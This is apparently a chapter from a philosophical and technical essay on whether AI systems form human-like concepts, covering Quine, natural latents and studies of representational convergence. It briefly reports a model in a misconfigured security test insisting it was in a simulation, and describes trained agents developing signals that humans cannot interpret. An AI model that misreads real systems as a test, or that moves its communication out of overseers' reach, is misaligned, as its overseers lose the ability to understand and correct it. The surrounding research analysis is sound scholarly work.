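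Nagel thought that Davidson had made reality depend on what human beings can conceive. Edward defends Davidson with the example of a child who watches a game of chess. One player resigns because the other can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain this and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests show that the child will never be able to understand a mate this complicated. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as king and move. So even if our language could express every truth that an alien could state, we might be unable to understand some of those statements. This answers Nagel's objection, but it also means that a superintelligence could use only human concepts and still give explanations we could never follow.

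### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Davidson's account of interpretation builds on the work of the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how a linguist could translate a completely unknown language. Suppose a speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. *Quine’s Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* quotes a passage explaining that the same situations would prompt a speaker to agree to "gavagai" whichever of these it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but he would first have to translate "the same", and he could adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings.

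According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine held that there is no objective basis for choosing "rabbit" over rival translations. He thought that a question of meaning has no answer if everything people are disposed to say leaves it open.

An AI that always uses the word "rabbit" correctly has therefore not shown that its ontology contains rabbits. But if Quine is right, a difference in ontology that could never affect what a speaker says is hardly a difference, and not one to fear. A difference in concepts matters to the argument for conflict only if it eventually affects behaviour, for example when a system responds to a new situation in a way humans never would.

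Quine's linguist could only watch and listen. Researchers can look inside a neural network, but it can still be hard to tell what its internal states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. It might represent dogs, in which case the horse causes a mistake. Or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case there is no mistake. Correlations alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. If the system goes on to predict barking, for instance, "dog" is the better interpretation.

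### Distinctions that nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues apply the idea of partial failure to language models. They call the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses *M*. Some of these correspond well enough to human concepts, such as refusal, location or sentiment, and they form a subset of *M* called *H*. Whatever remains is

*X* = *M* \ *H*,

which means everything in *M* that is not in *H*. A member of *X* is a distinction that the model uses and for which people have no adequate concept. Human concepts that the model lacks are outside *M* altogether.

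Researchers can find a representation without knowing what it means, because locating it and interpreting it are separate tasks. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which researchers can change to see what happens. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues describe, researchers found a pattern of activity connected with refusing requests. Removing the pattern made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. The researchers knew what to call the pattern because they had set out to find one for refusal.

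Suppose instead that researchers start with a pattern that recurs across many texts. Adding it changes how the model plans its answers, removing it reverses the change, and adding random patterns of the same size does neither. These results hold up on new data. The researchers then know where the pattern is, when it appears and what it does. If every description they try still fits some of the texts and fails on others, the pattern is a candidate for *X*.

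Pierucci and colleagues imagine a representation in an AI model that responds to a deceptive promise, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step in a computer program that changes its result. It also responds to a deceptive cadence, a sequence of chords that seems about to end a piece of music and then goes elsewhere. We might label this representation "overturned expectations", but the model might be using a narrower distinction that excludes most overturned expectations and includes these for a reason we cannot find.

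The closest real examples involve the senses. Neural networks have learned maps of smells that place molecules according to how people perceive them, and one such map also predicts the responses of distantly related animals. People have no names for most positions on this map, which shows that a set of distinctions can be useful without words for them. But the map describes how things smell to people, so it can hardly be beyond human understanding.

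The definition of *X* is also ambiguous, because *H* depends on which concepts are "available" to people. If that means concepts people have today, *X* may well have members, and some would move into *H* as people learned to think about them, as they did with transfinite numbers. If it means every concept people could ever form, *X* contains only concepts we could never learn. Experiments that fail to find a label cannot distinguish concepts we lack today from concepts we could never learn. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a representation that makes distant words more likely to share a feature of their spelling. It seems to belong in neither version of *X*, because Pierucci and colleagues say anyone could describe it completely once somebody had found it.

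### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a model has more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. It compares the sizes of two infinite sets, and it runs as follows:

1. Write the state of a network at some moment as a list of numbers, one for each unit.
2. Call any set of states a *property*. The states in which the model is representing Paris form one such set, but so does any random scattering of states.
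3. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, whether it consists of words, formulas or computer code. We can put all such strings in order, starting with those of one symbol, then those of two, and so on. Every description then has a place in the list, so descriptions are *countable*. Each one picks out at most one property, so the properties that we can describe are countable too.
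4. If the numbers in a state can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states. Cantor proved that the sets of such states are *uncountable*, which means that no list could include them all.
5. Some properties therefore have no description.

Cantor's proof shows that no list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on can be complete if there are infinitely many states. Given an endless sequence of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, let Q be a property that each state zₙ has exactly when it lacks Pₙ. Q then differs from P₁ on z₁, from P₂ on z₂, and so on, so Q is not on the list. The same method finds a missing property for any other list.

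The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about what AI systems understand. Pierucci and colleagues state that the argument concerns possible properties, most of which are arbitrary sets that no model represents. To count as a representation, an internal structure has to track something reliably and play a part in the model's computation. Temperature, for example, varies continuously, so there are uncountably many sets of temperatures, and almost none of them has a description. But a thermostat uses only one distinction, whether the room is below 20 degrees.

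The same counting argument applies to brains. If the activity of nerve cells varies continuously, your brain also has uncountably many properties, and your friends have only countably many descriptions of them. Nobody concludes from this that friends can't understand each other's concepts, so the argument cannot show that machines differ from people.

Real networks are also finite, because computers store each number with limited precision. A network with *N* possible states has 2^*N* properties, and in principle we could describe any of them by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say the remaining gap is one of length. A network of ten units, each either on or off, has 1,024 states and about 10^308 properties. Specifying any one of these properties takes 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state, which would fit in about two lines of text. With a hundred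 units, the same method needs about 10^30 answers, which nobody could write down. Most of these properties have no much shorter description, because there are far fewer short strings than properties.

But every property that a real network uses has a finite description, because the whole network fits in a finite computer file. That file, together with an instruction such as "the states that switch this unit on", describes the property exactly, and usually far more briefly than a list of states would. The description might still be billions of numbers in which nobody can see a pattern, and then we would not understand it. How much of such a description people could come to understand depends on human minds, so we cannot work it out by counting properties.

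### Whether *X* has any members

This leaves an empirical question, as Pierucci and colleagues say. Current research is poorly suited to answering it because most methods search for concepts people already have. A *probe*, for example, is a small program that learns to detect a feature in a model's internal activity from examples people have labelled. Other methods start from a contrast researchers choose or a written description of a personality trait. Even when a method looks for structure without labels, researchers usually judge it by whether they can find sensible names for the results. Quine saw a similar bias in translation. In a passage Davidson quotes, he writes that we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own" in the process of understanding it.

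This bias could explain why nobody has found a member of *X*, but it isn't evidence that *X* has members. The detailed examples in the paper are all hypothetical. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss a real incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a misconfigured security test, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it had reached real systems. They warn against treating this as an example of *X*. Investigators could not tell whether the model took its situation to be simulated or real, but anyone can understand both possibilities.

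There is reason to expect language models to share many human concepts. They learn mostly from human writing, which is full of human categories, and developers then train them further on human instructions and judgements. But this training does not require the steps between a model's input and output to correspond to anything people could name.

Some kinds of training also give human language much less influence. When researchers train AI agents to cooperate on a task, the agents can develop signals that work almost perfectly but are hard for people to interpret. Agents that start with human language can drift away from it if training rewards only success at the task. In one set of experiments, the signals also changed how the agents represented what they perceived. An unreadable code may still express familiar concepts, as Morse code does. But if AI systems trained their successors mainly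 to work with other AI systems, the successors would be under less pressure to keep human categories, and members of *X* would be more likely to appear.

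## Arguments that capable minds would form the same concepts

Every mind that learns from experience learns about the same world, where spring follows winter and dropped cups fall. If training rewards an AI system for good predictions, its world model has to capture regularities like these, and people have had to learn many of the same ones to get by. If this simple argument is right, people and AI systems should come to share most of their concepts, which would count against step 2.

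Two well-known theorems describe when different minds come to agree on the probabilities of events, but minds can agree on those probabilities without sharing concepts.

### When predictions come to agree

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two agents who start with different probabilities for how events will unfold, see the same evidence, and update by the rules of probability. If neither agent gives zero probability to anything the other thinks has some chance of happening, both must give probability 1 to their predictions merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as the evidence grows.

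For example, Ann and Ben watch someone toss a coin that may be biased. Ann starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Ben expects tails, as strongly as if he had already seen eight tails in a row. After ten tosses with seven heads, Ann gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads and Ben gives it 40%. After a thousand tosses with 700 heads, Ann's figure is 70% and Ben's is 69%.

If Ben had instead been certain that the coin was fair, he would still put the chance of heads at 50% after a thousand tosses, or a million. He would have given no chance to the biases that Ann thought possible, so no evidence could move him towards her view. This problem is hard to avoid in a model of the whole world, because a system gives no chance to a hypothesis it cannot represent. People and AI systems also learn from different evidence, and the theorem doesn't show how long merging takes.

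In his agreement theorem, published in 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two agents with different evidence must assign the same probability to an event if two conditions hold. First, they must have started from the same probabilities, known as a common prior. Second, their current probabilities for the event must be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

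For example, suppose a card has a number from 1 to 4 on it, all equally likely, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that the number is 1 or 4. Both know that Ann will learn whether it is above 2 and that Ben will learn whether it is 4. The card is a 1. Ann learns that it is 1 or 2, so she announces a probability of one half. Ben learns only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he announces one third. If Ann had learned that the number was 3 or 4, she could have worked out from Ben's announcement that it was 3, and she would have changed her probability to zero. She repeats "one half", so Ben can work out that the number is 1 or 2, and he changes his probability to one half as well.

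A person and an AI system have little reason to start from the same prior, and the person may not trust what the AI announces. Even if they met every condition, they would agree only on the probability of an event that both could already describe.

### Equal predictions, different concepts

Two agents can agree on every probability and still think in quite different terms. The AI researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin *Natural Latents* with this problem, which they trace to Quine. The agents may differ in their *latent variables*, the quantities that a model infers to explain its observations but does not observe.

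Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. "Heads coins" land heads 70% of the time, and "tails coins" land heads 30% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Ann's model has a latent variable for the kind of coin, which never changes. After each toss, she updates her belief about the kind and uses that belief to predict the next toss.

Ben has never thought about kinds of coin. He keeps track of the *lead*, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, and uses a formula that turns a lead of *d* into a prediction:

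chance of heads = 0.3 + 0.4 × (7/3)^*d* ÷ (1 + (7/3)^*d*)

With a lead of 3, Ann and Ben both give the next toss a 67% chance of heads. Their models agree on the probability of every possible sequence of tosses, so no experiment with the coin could provide evidence for one model over the other. But Ann is thinking about a permanent property of the coin, while Ben is thinking about a number that goes up and down.

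### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Ann can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Ben's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. They want a guarantee that holds for any latent variable Ben might use, within certain limits.

They divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Here X₁ can be the first hundred tosses and X₂ the next hundred. Ann and Ben have to give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ together. Each agent's latent, written Λ, also has to satisfy *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ:

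P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Ann's latent satisfies this, because once you know the kind of coin, the first hundred tosses don't help you predict the next hundred. Ben's lead after the first hundred tosses also satisfies it, because it contains all the information those tosses give about later ones.

The other condition is *redundancy*. It requires that you can recover the latent from either part alone:

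Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The theorem states that Ann has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. In the exact case, the proof that a natural latent is enough takes four steps:

1. Fix any value of Ben's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. Anything computed from X₁ is therefore independent of anything computed from X₂. In particular, f₁(X₁) is independent of f₂(X₂).
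3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Ann's latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So each value of Ben's latent leaves only one possible value for Ann's, which makes hers a function of his.

Ann's latent must also be redundant. Ben could memorize the first hundred tosses and use X₁ itself as his latent, since nothing about X₁ is then left to depend on X₂. Ann's latent can be a function of Ben's only if she can recover it from X₁. Ben could equally well use X₂, so she must be able to recover it from X₂ too.

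Anyone who sees a hundred tosses of a coin from the mint can identify its kind by which side came up more often, and will be wrong less than once in 40,000 tries. Either half of the tosses is enough to identify it, so the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent. As the theorem implies, Ben can translate it into his own terms, in which a heads coin is one with a positive lead.

The translation does not work in the other direction. A heads coin will have a lead of about 40 after a hundred tosses, but the lead could easily be 34 or 46. Ben's lead is not a natural latent, because you cannot work out the lead after the first hundred tosses from the second hundred.

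Wentworth and Lorell also consider two batches of a thousand tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. If you have seen one batch, you have on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Their theorem then shows that if you know the bias instead, you have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

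The bias satisfies mediation perfectly but redundancy only roughly, because a thousand tosses determine it to within about three percentage points. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch, but the rounded value captures less of what the batches have in common. Everyday concepts are likely to be approximate in the same way. The theorem allows for this, since small errors in the conditions cause only a small uncertainty in the translation.

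### Where the conditions fail

Now let X₁ and X₂ each be a single toss of the same coin from the mint. The tosses are related, because a head on the first makes a heads coin more likely. Two heads come up 29% of the time, compared with 25% for independent tosses. But no natural latent explains this. A natural latent would have to be a quantity you could work out from either toss alone, with both tosses always giving the same answer. Since all four combinations of heads and tails can happen, the answer would have to be the same for heads as for tails, and a constant can't explain why the tosses are related.

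Ann can still explain the relation by the kind of coin, and Ben can explain it by the result of the first toss. They agree on all the probabilities, but if Ben guessed the kind of coin from his latent, he would be wrong 30% of the time.

Some familiar concepts look more like this case than like the long run of tosses. You cannot tell from one atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. A tuft of fur, a bark or a drop of blood would be enough, so "dog" may be a natural latent over larger parts. For learning about dogs in general, the parts have to be large groups of dogs, because a single dog may be atypical and have, for example, three legs.

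### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem describes what follows if natural latents exist. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the further claim that they are common in the world and that most human concepts are natural latents. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post by a critic, describes these abstractions as fairly simple summaries of the information relevant for prediction.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: many different kinds of minds would converge on roughly the same abstractions, people mostly use these abstractions already, and the abstractions come from information that still matters far from its source.

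Very little information lasts over a distance. On a billiard table, each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's angle. An error of a nanometre that doubled with every collision would grow to about a metre after thirty. In a gas, collisions quickly scramble the molecules' positions, but you can still measure the temperature in any sizeable part of the container. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about a distant part of the gas by measuring this one. Temperature is therefore close to a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell use it as a standard example.

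Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. A baby can often learn "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte images, and any way of sorting them into apples and non-apples is a possible meaning of the word. A learner who considered every meaning equally likely would need to see practically every image. Babies must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings, and Wentworth thinks that natural abstractions supply it. This is good evidence that people share a short list, but weaker evidence about AI systems, because babies have human brains and senses like the adults who teach them.

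The theorem shows only that the information in natural latents is somewhere in whatever a mind uses as its concepts, not that the mind would use the latents themselves. Ben could record the first hundred tosses in an unbreakable code, and the kind of coin would still be a function of his record. Wentworth accepts in the AXRP interview that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. But he expects the pressure for robust strategies, which still work when the data change a little, to favour natural abstractions.

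Wentworth and Lorell give two more reasons. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity would save space by using it. It is also the largest summary that satisfies redundancy, so a system that cannot rely on any single input would benefit from tracking it. Both reasons are plausible, but neither proves what training would produce.

### A mind that predicts better than we do

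The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but a superintelligence would predict many things much better than we do. Suppose a machine films each toss with a high-speed camera and calculates how the coin will land. Its predictions no longer match Ann's, and it doesn't need the idea of a heads coin.

One reply is that the agents only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to changes of scientific theory. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory has latents that explain everything connecting those parts, then the old theory's natural latents carry over to the new one. For example, general relativity has to give nearly the same results as Newton's theory of gravity wherever Newton's theory worked. An AI with better physics than ours would still have to predict the tides correctly. Goals whose concepts do not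 carry over are a separate problem.

There may also be limits to how much intelligence can improve prediction. Nate Soares, co-author of the takeover story that Conitzer discusses, gives the example of predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas, long after anyone last measured it. A being that knew the starting conditions almost perfectly and could simulate every collision would get it right. With much less knowledge or computing power, even a superintelligence could do no better than use a standard probability distribution based on the average energy of the particles. A mind far more intelligent than ours could therefore still need our concept of energy to make this prediction.

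These replies work best for subjects we already predict well. People may be close to the limit of how well a box of gas can be predicted, but hardly anyone would say the same about disease, the economy or persuasion, and a superintelligence would have most of its advantage in subjects like those. The theorem gives us no reason to expect that a superintelligence would share our concepts in subjects we predict badly.

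The theorem also doesn't limit what else the AI's model can contain. Ben could express Ann's concept, but he also had one that she lacked. A superintelligence might likewise have all of our best concepts and many more of its own. So even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, a model could use distinctions that people have no concept for, the set that Pierucci and colleagues call *X*.

### Scale, senses and purposes

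Natural latents depend on which parts of the world you compare. Two cylinders of gas separated by a sliding piston that blocks heat settle at a shared pressure, but their temperatures may differ. If a fixed metal wall separates them instead, they settle at a shared temperature, but their pressures may differ.

Which concepts are useful also depends on scale. Temperature describes a large amount of gas that has had time to settle, so a creature the size of a molecule would have little use for it. A creature with different senses would start from different observations and might never divide the world into the same parts we do.

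Wentworth replies that physics favours some divisions over others. Things directly affect only what is near them in space and time, so it makes sense to group neighbouring things and compare groups that are far apart. A concept that combined a bit of Jupiter, a bit of Mars and a bit of a hat would be useless to anyone. This rules out a huge number of strange concepts but leaves many reasonable ones.

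When more than one concept is natural, the choice between them can depend on purpose. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, objects that people once counted whales as fish and later changed their minds. Wentworth answers that whales have a lot in common with both fish and mammals, and that the natural versions of these categories can overlap. "Fish" is more useful for thinking about the shape of a whale's body, and "mammal" for thinking about its genes and metabolism, which interest biologists more. This is a sensible account of whales, but it means that two minds with different interests could use different natural concepts.

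Concepts that people invented can also pass the test. A country's laws exist only because people made them, but the behaviour of police officers, judges and citizens reflects them. An alien could learn much of the law by studying any large group of the country's people. It would predict their behaviour badly if it ignored the law, and describing the country differently would not change the law.

Wentworth concedes that his framework, which is about probabilities, does not handle mathematical concepts such as a group in algebra at all, even though he considers them very natural. He expects a more general theory to cover them.

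The hypothesis is also hard to test, because it covers only "most" concepts and "many" minds. Wentworth says that some human concepts may miss the natural boundaries. When two systems don't share a concept, a defender can call it one of the exceptions. Experiments that compare AI systems with each other and with people can at least show how common the exceptions are.

### Whether values are natural

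If human values were natural latents, an AI that modelled people well would have a concept of what we want, and its developers might be able to define its goal in terms of that concept. Wentworth observes that people care about things like trees and windows, and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields. A good theory of abstraction would therefore greatly narrow the search for what people value.

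But the things people value are easier to identify than the values themselves. Two neighbours can have the same concept of a forest and disagree about whether to cut it down. Human values would meet the redundancy condition only if you could recover them from any one group of people, and groups differ. What they all share may be too little to guide an AI. An AI might learn from it that people don't want to starve, for instance, but not how to divide the land.

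"What people would approve of if they saw it" may also be a natural concept, and an AI could learn it from much the same evidence as "what is good for people." The two overlap in most cases but differ when something harmful looks good.

Even an AI with a perfect concept of human values could have other goals, since step 3 can hold without step 2.

### Soares's criticisms

Soares reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. He had pursued the same hope and liked many of Wentworth's intuitions, but he thought the technical results were much weaker than Wentworth made them sound. One theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and Soares could not find out what it implied about things that are finite in number, such as windows.

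Another result described what probability distributions must look like if a short summary can hold everything relevant in the evidence. Soares replied that the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap in his theorems.

The complaint about infinity does not apply to the 2025 theorem, which works for two observables and gives explicit error bounds. The theorem does not explain why good summaries are so common. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist, and their examples of systems that have one, such as gases and dice, are much simpler than windows or promises.

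Soares suspects that any definition of "natural abstraction" loose enough to include windows would also include a great many others. The ones a mind paid attention to would then depend on its design, training and objectives. On that view, an AI could use only natural abstractions and still use a very different set from ours.

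## What comparisons of neural networks with each other and with people show

Experiments can partly test Soares's suspicion. If the abstractions a mind uses depend on its design, training and objectives, neural networks that differ in all three should form different representations. If they form similar ones anyway, either the concepts come from the world or the networks have something else in common.

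### How to compare two networks

To compare two neural networks, researchers feed both the same items and check whether the items that are close together in one network's internal activity are also close together in the other's. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Comparing the activity number by number would be pointless, since the fortieth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the fortieth in the other.

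Suppose the items are the words *dog*, *wolf*, *salmon*, *trout*, *oak* and *elm*. Both networks put dog next to wolf, salmon next to trout, and oak next to elm. But one network puts the fish fairly close to the dog and the wolf and the trees far away, while the other puts the trees fairly close and the fish far away. The networks agree *locally*, because every word has the same nearest neighbour in both, but disagree *globally*, because the pairs are arranged differently relative to each other.

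The usual local measure is *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each item, researchers find the *k* nearest items in each network, calculate what share the two networks have in common, and average this over all items. If *k* is 10, a score of 0.3 means the networks share three out of ten neighbours on average.

A common global measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Write Kᵢⱼ for the similarity of items *i* and *j* in one network and Lᵢⱼ for their similarity in the other, after subtracting averages. Then

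CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if one network's table of similarities is a scaled copy of the other's, and close to 0 if the tables have nothing in common. Perfect global agreement guarantees perfect local agreement, but the six words show that the reverse is false.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same statistical model of the reality behind their data, whatever kind of data they learn from. They compared the networks to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, pictures and text are the shadows.

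Some of their evidence came from 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. The models that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed in many ways. They also compared vision models, which processed pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which processed the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

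Despite that striking trend, the best score was only 0.16 out of 1, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

Networks might converge for three reasons. Each new task rules out some representations, so a system that has to do many things has fewer to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. By the same reasoning, a system built for one narrow purpose might not converge with the others, because it could use shortcuts that work only for that purpose.

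For one family of learning methods, they proved convergence in an idealized world. These methods learn which observations tend to occur together, and they end up measuring the similarity of *a* and *b* by

log [P(*a* and *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

Suppose that lightning and thunder each occur in one scene in 100, and that they occur together in one scene in 200. They then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, which gives a similarity of log 50, or about 3.9. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, both unique to it. Any two pictures would then occur together as often as the sentences for the same two events, so a network trained on either pictures or sentences would learn the same similarities.

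Real pictures and sentences don't meet this condition, because no sentence can convey everything in a photograph of a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't express an idea like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that such differences could limit how far models converge. When they gave language models more detailed captions, agreement with the vision models increased, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem.

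### Correcting for chance

Several groups tested the hypothesis again in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger networks can look more alike by accident.

Two unrelated networks can get a high CKA score by chance if they have many units and researchers test them on few items. Similarly, if you record a thousand facts about each of ten people, many of the facts will match by coincidence. Having more layers can also raise the reported score. Researchers don't know in advance which layers to compare, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The best of 1,600 accidental matches will usually be better than the best of 144. More capable models tend to have more units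 and more layers, so both effects can look like convergence.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows how high a score unrelated items can produce. They took the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero:

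corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 pictures and captions. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they then saw no systematic increase with model size. Other global measures behaved similarly. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, though the models matched only in which items were neighbours, not in how far away those neighbours were.

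Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis in which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on a single overall arrangement. This would still be good news for anyone who hopes that AI systems will share our concepts, since much of what a concept does is group similar things together.

### More pictures and finer distinctions

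Even this weaker version depends on how many pictures researchers use. A collection of only 1,024 pictures may contain nothing closer to a sports car than a tractor, so the tractor can be the car's nearest neighbour in two models that have little else in common.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, added more pictures. In a large collection, a vision model might match a photo of a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches the photo's caption with one about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible. For one vision model and one language model, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test, so the fall was not just a result of the test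 getting harder.

Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the neighbourhood always contained 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 pictures in a collection of 15 million. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was agreement about broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also asked whether the captions were too short. They had another AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection that sorts pictures into classes. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between vision and language models only up to about 100–250 words. It then reached 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that compares the ranking of all the distances, and 83–92% on CKA, which depends mostly on the broadest differences. The language models agreed closely with each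 other about fine differences within a class, so those differences were not noise.

Some of their results show more agreement than the fall to 0.008 suggests. When they ranked distances only among pictures of the same class, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of that between vision models. Counting exact neighbours among millions is a severe test, because two models can rank pictures in a similar order and still differ in their top ten.

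They also checked whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported had continued. Using 55 language models, they found that it partly continued on tests of text prediction and everyday common sense. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, agreement with the vision models had levelled off among the more recent language models. The vision models stayed the same throughout, so agreement might have kept rising with better ones. However, it levelled off with four vision models of different sizes.

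Fine distinctions matter more than broad ones for step 2. An AI system that shared our category of vehicles but divided it up differently would apply a rule about vehicles correctly in ordinary cases. But it might misapply the rule to a mobility scooter or a child's pedal car, which are the cases where Pachocki expects trouble.

### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading. Mutual nearest neighbours, the local measure, ignores distances, while CKA, the global measure, depends on how similar items are. The two results might therefore differ because only one measure uses distances, not because one is local and the other global.

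You et al. needed a global measure that ignored distances, so they built a *minimum spanning tree* for each network and counted the links that each pair of trees shared. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items using the least total length of links, and for 1,024 items it has 1,023 links. On the same 204 pairs of models, this agreement also remained after correcting for chance and generally increased with capability.

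They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. A 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 91% on a lenient setting, to 39% on a stricter one, and to almost nothing on an even stricter one. On these settings, the overall score for the trees fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value, and the score for neighbours fell almost as fast. Stricter settings are bound to give lower scores, but the increase with capability also became weaker. More capable models seem to agree more about which things are related, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how closely those things are related.

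The tree is not fully independent of the local measure, because the link from any item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree. If many items have the same nearest neighbours in two networks, the networks' trees will therefore share many links. This probably helps explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as before, so the objection about broad categories applies here too.

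### Untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models were more alike before training than after it. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to models from eight families. Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are, of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. If networks become alike by learning about the same world, the untrained models should have been less alike.

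The trained models may still have learned something in common, even though they scored as less alike than the untrained ones. Untrained networks of similar design probably process text in similar ways, so texts that share many words end up close together in all of them. Gröger and colleagues also found that chance inflates CKA scores. But the neighbour measure, which is much less prone to this, also gave the untrained models a higher score (0.592) than the trained ones (0.435). A high score between two trained networks may therefore be due in large part to their design.

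Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them got right (0.830). If models converged because they represented reality correctly, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, while a question about science or everyday life can be answered correctly in many ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it separately.

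Similarity also depended on the stage of processing. The researchers divided each network at the layer where they could first predict from its activity whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models may process a question similarly at first and quite differently later. This matters for understanding a new AI system by studying an old one, because the later layers have more to do with what the system finally does.

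### Networks and human judgements

Most comparisons with people use a simple task in which participants see three things and choose the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third item affects which two seem to belong together. Tomato and milk go together as food when the third item is a table, but milk may go with wine as a drink if wine replaces the table. By showing each object alongside many others, researchers can learn how people see it in different contexts.

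The objects come from a list of 1,854, which allows about a billion different triplets. Researchers have collected 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) is one of the studies that score AI models against these answers. It finds the two objects in a triplet for which the model's representations are most similar, treats the third object as the model's choice, and counts how often people chose the same one.

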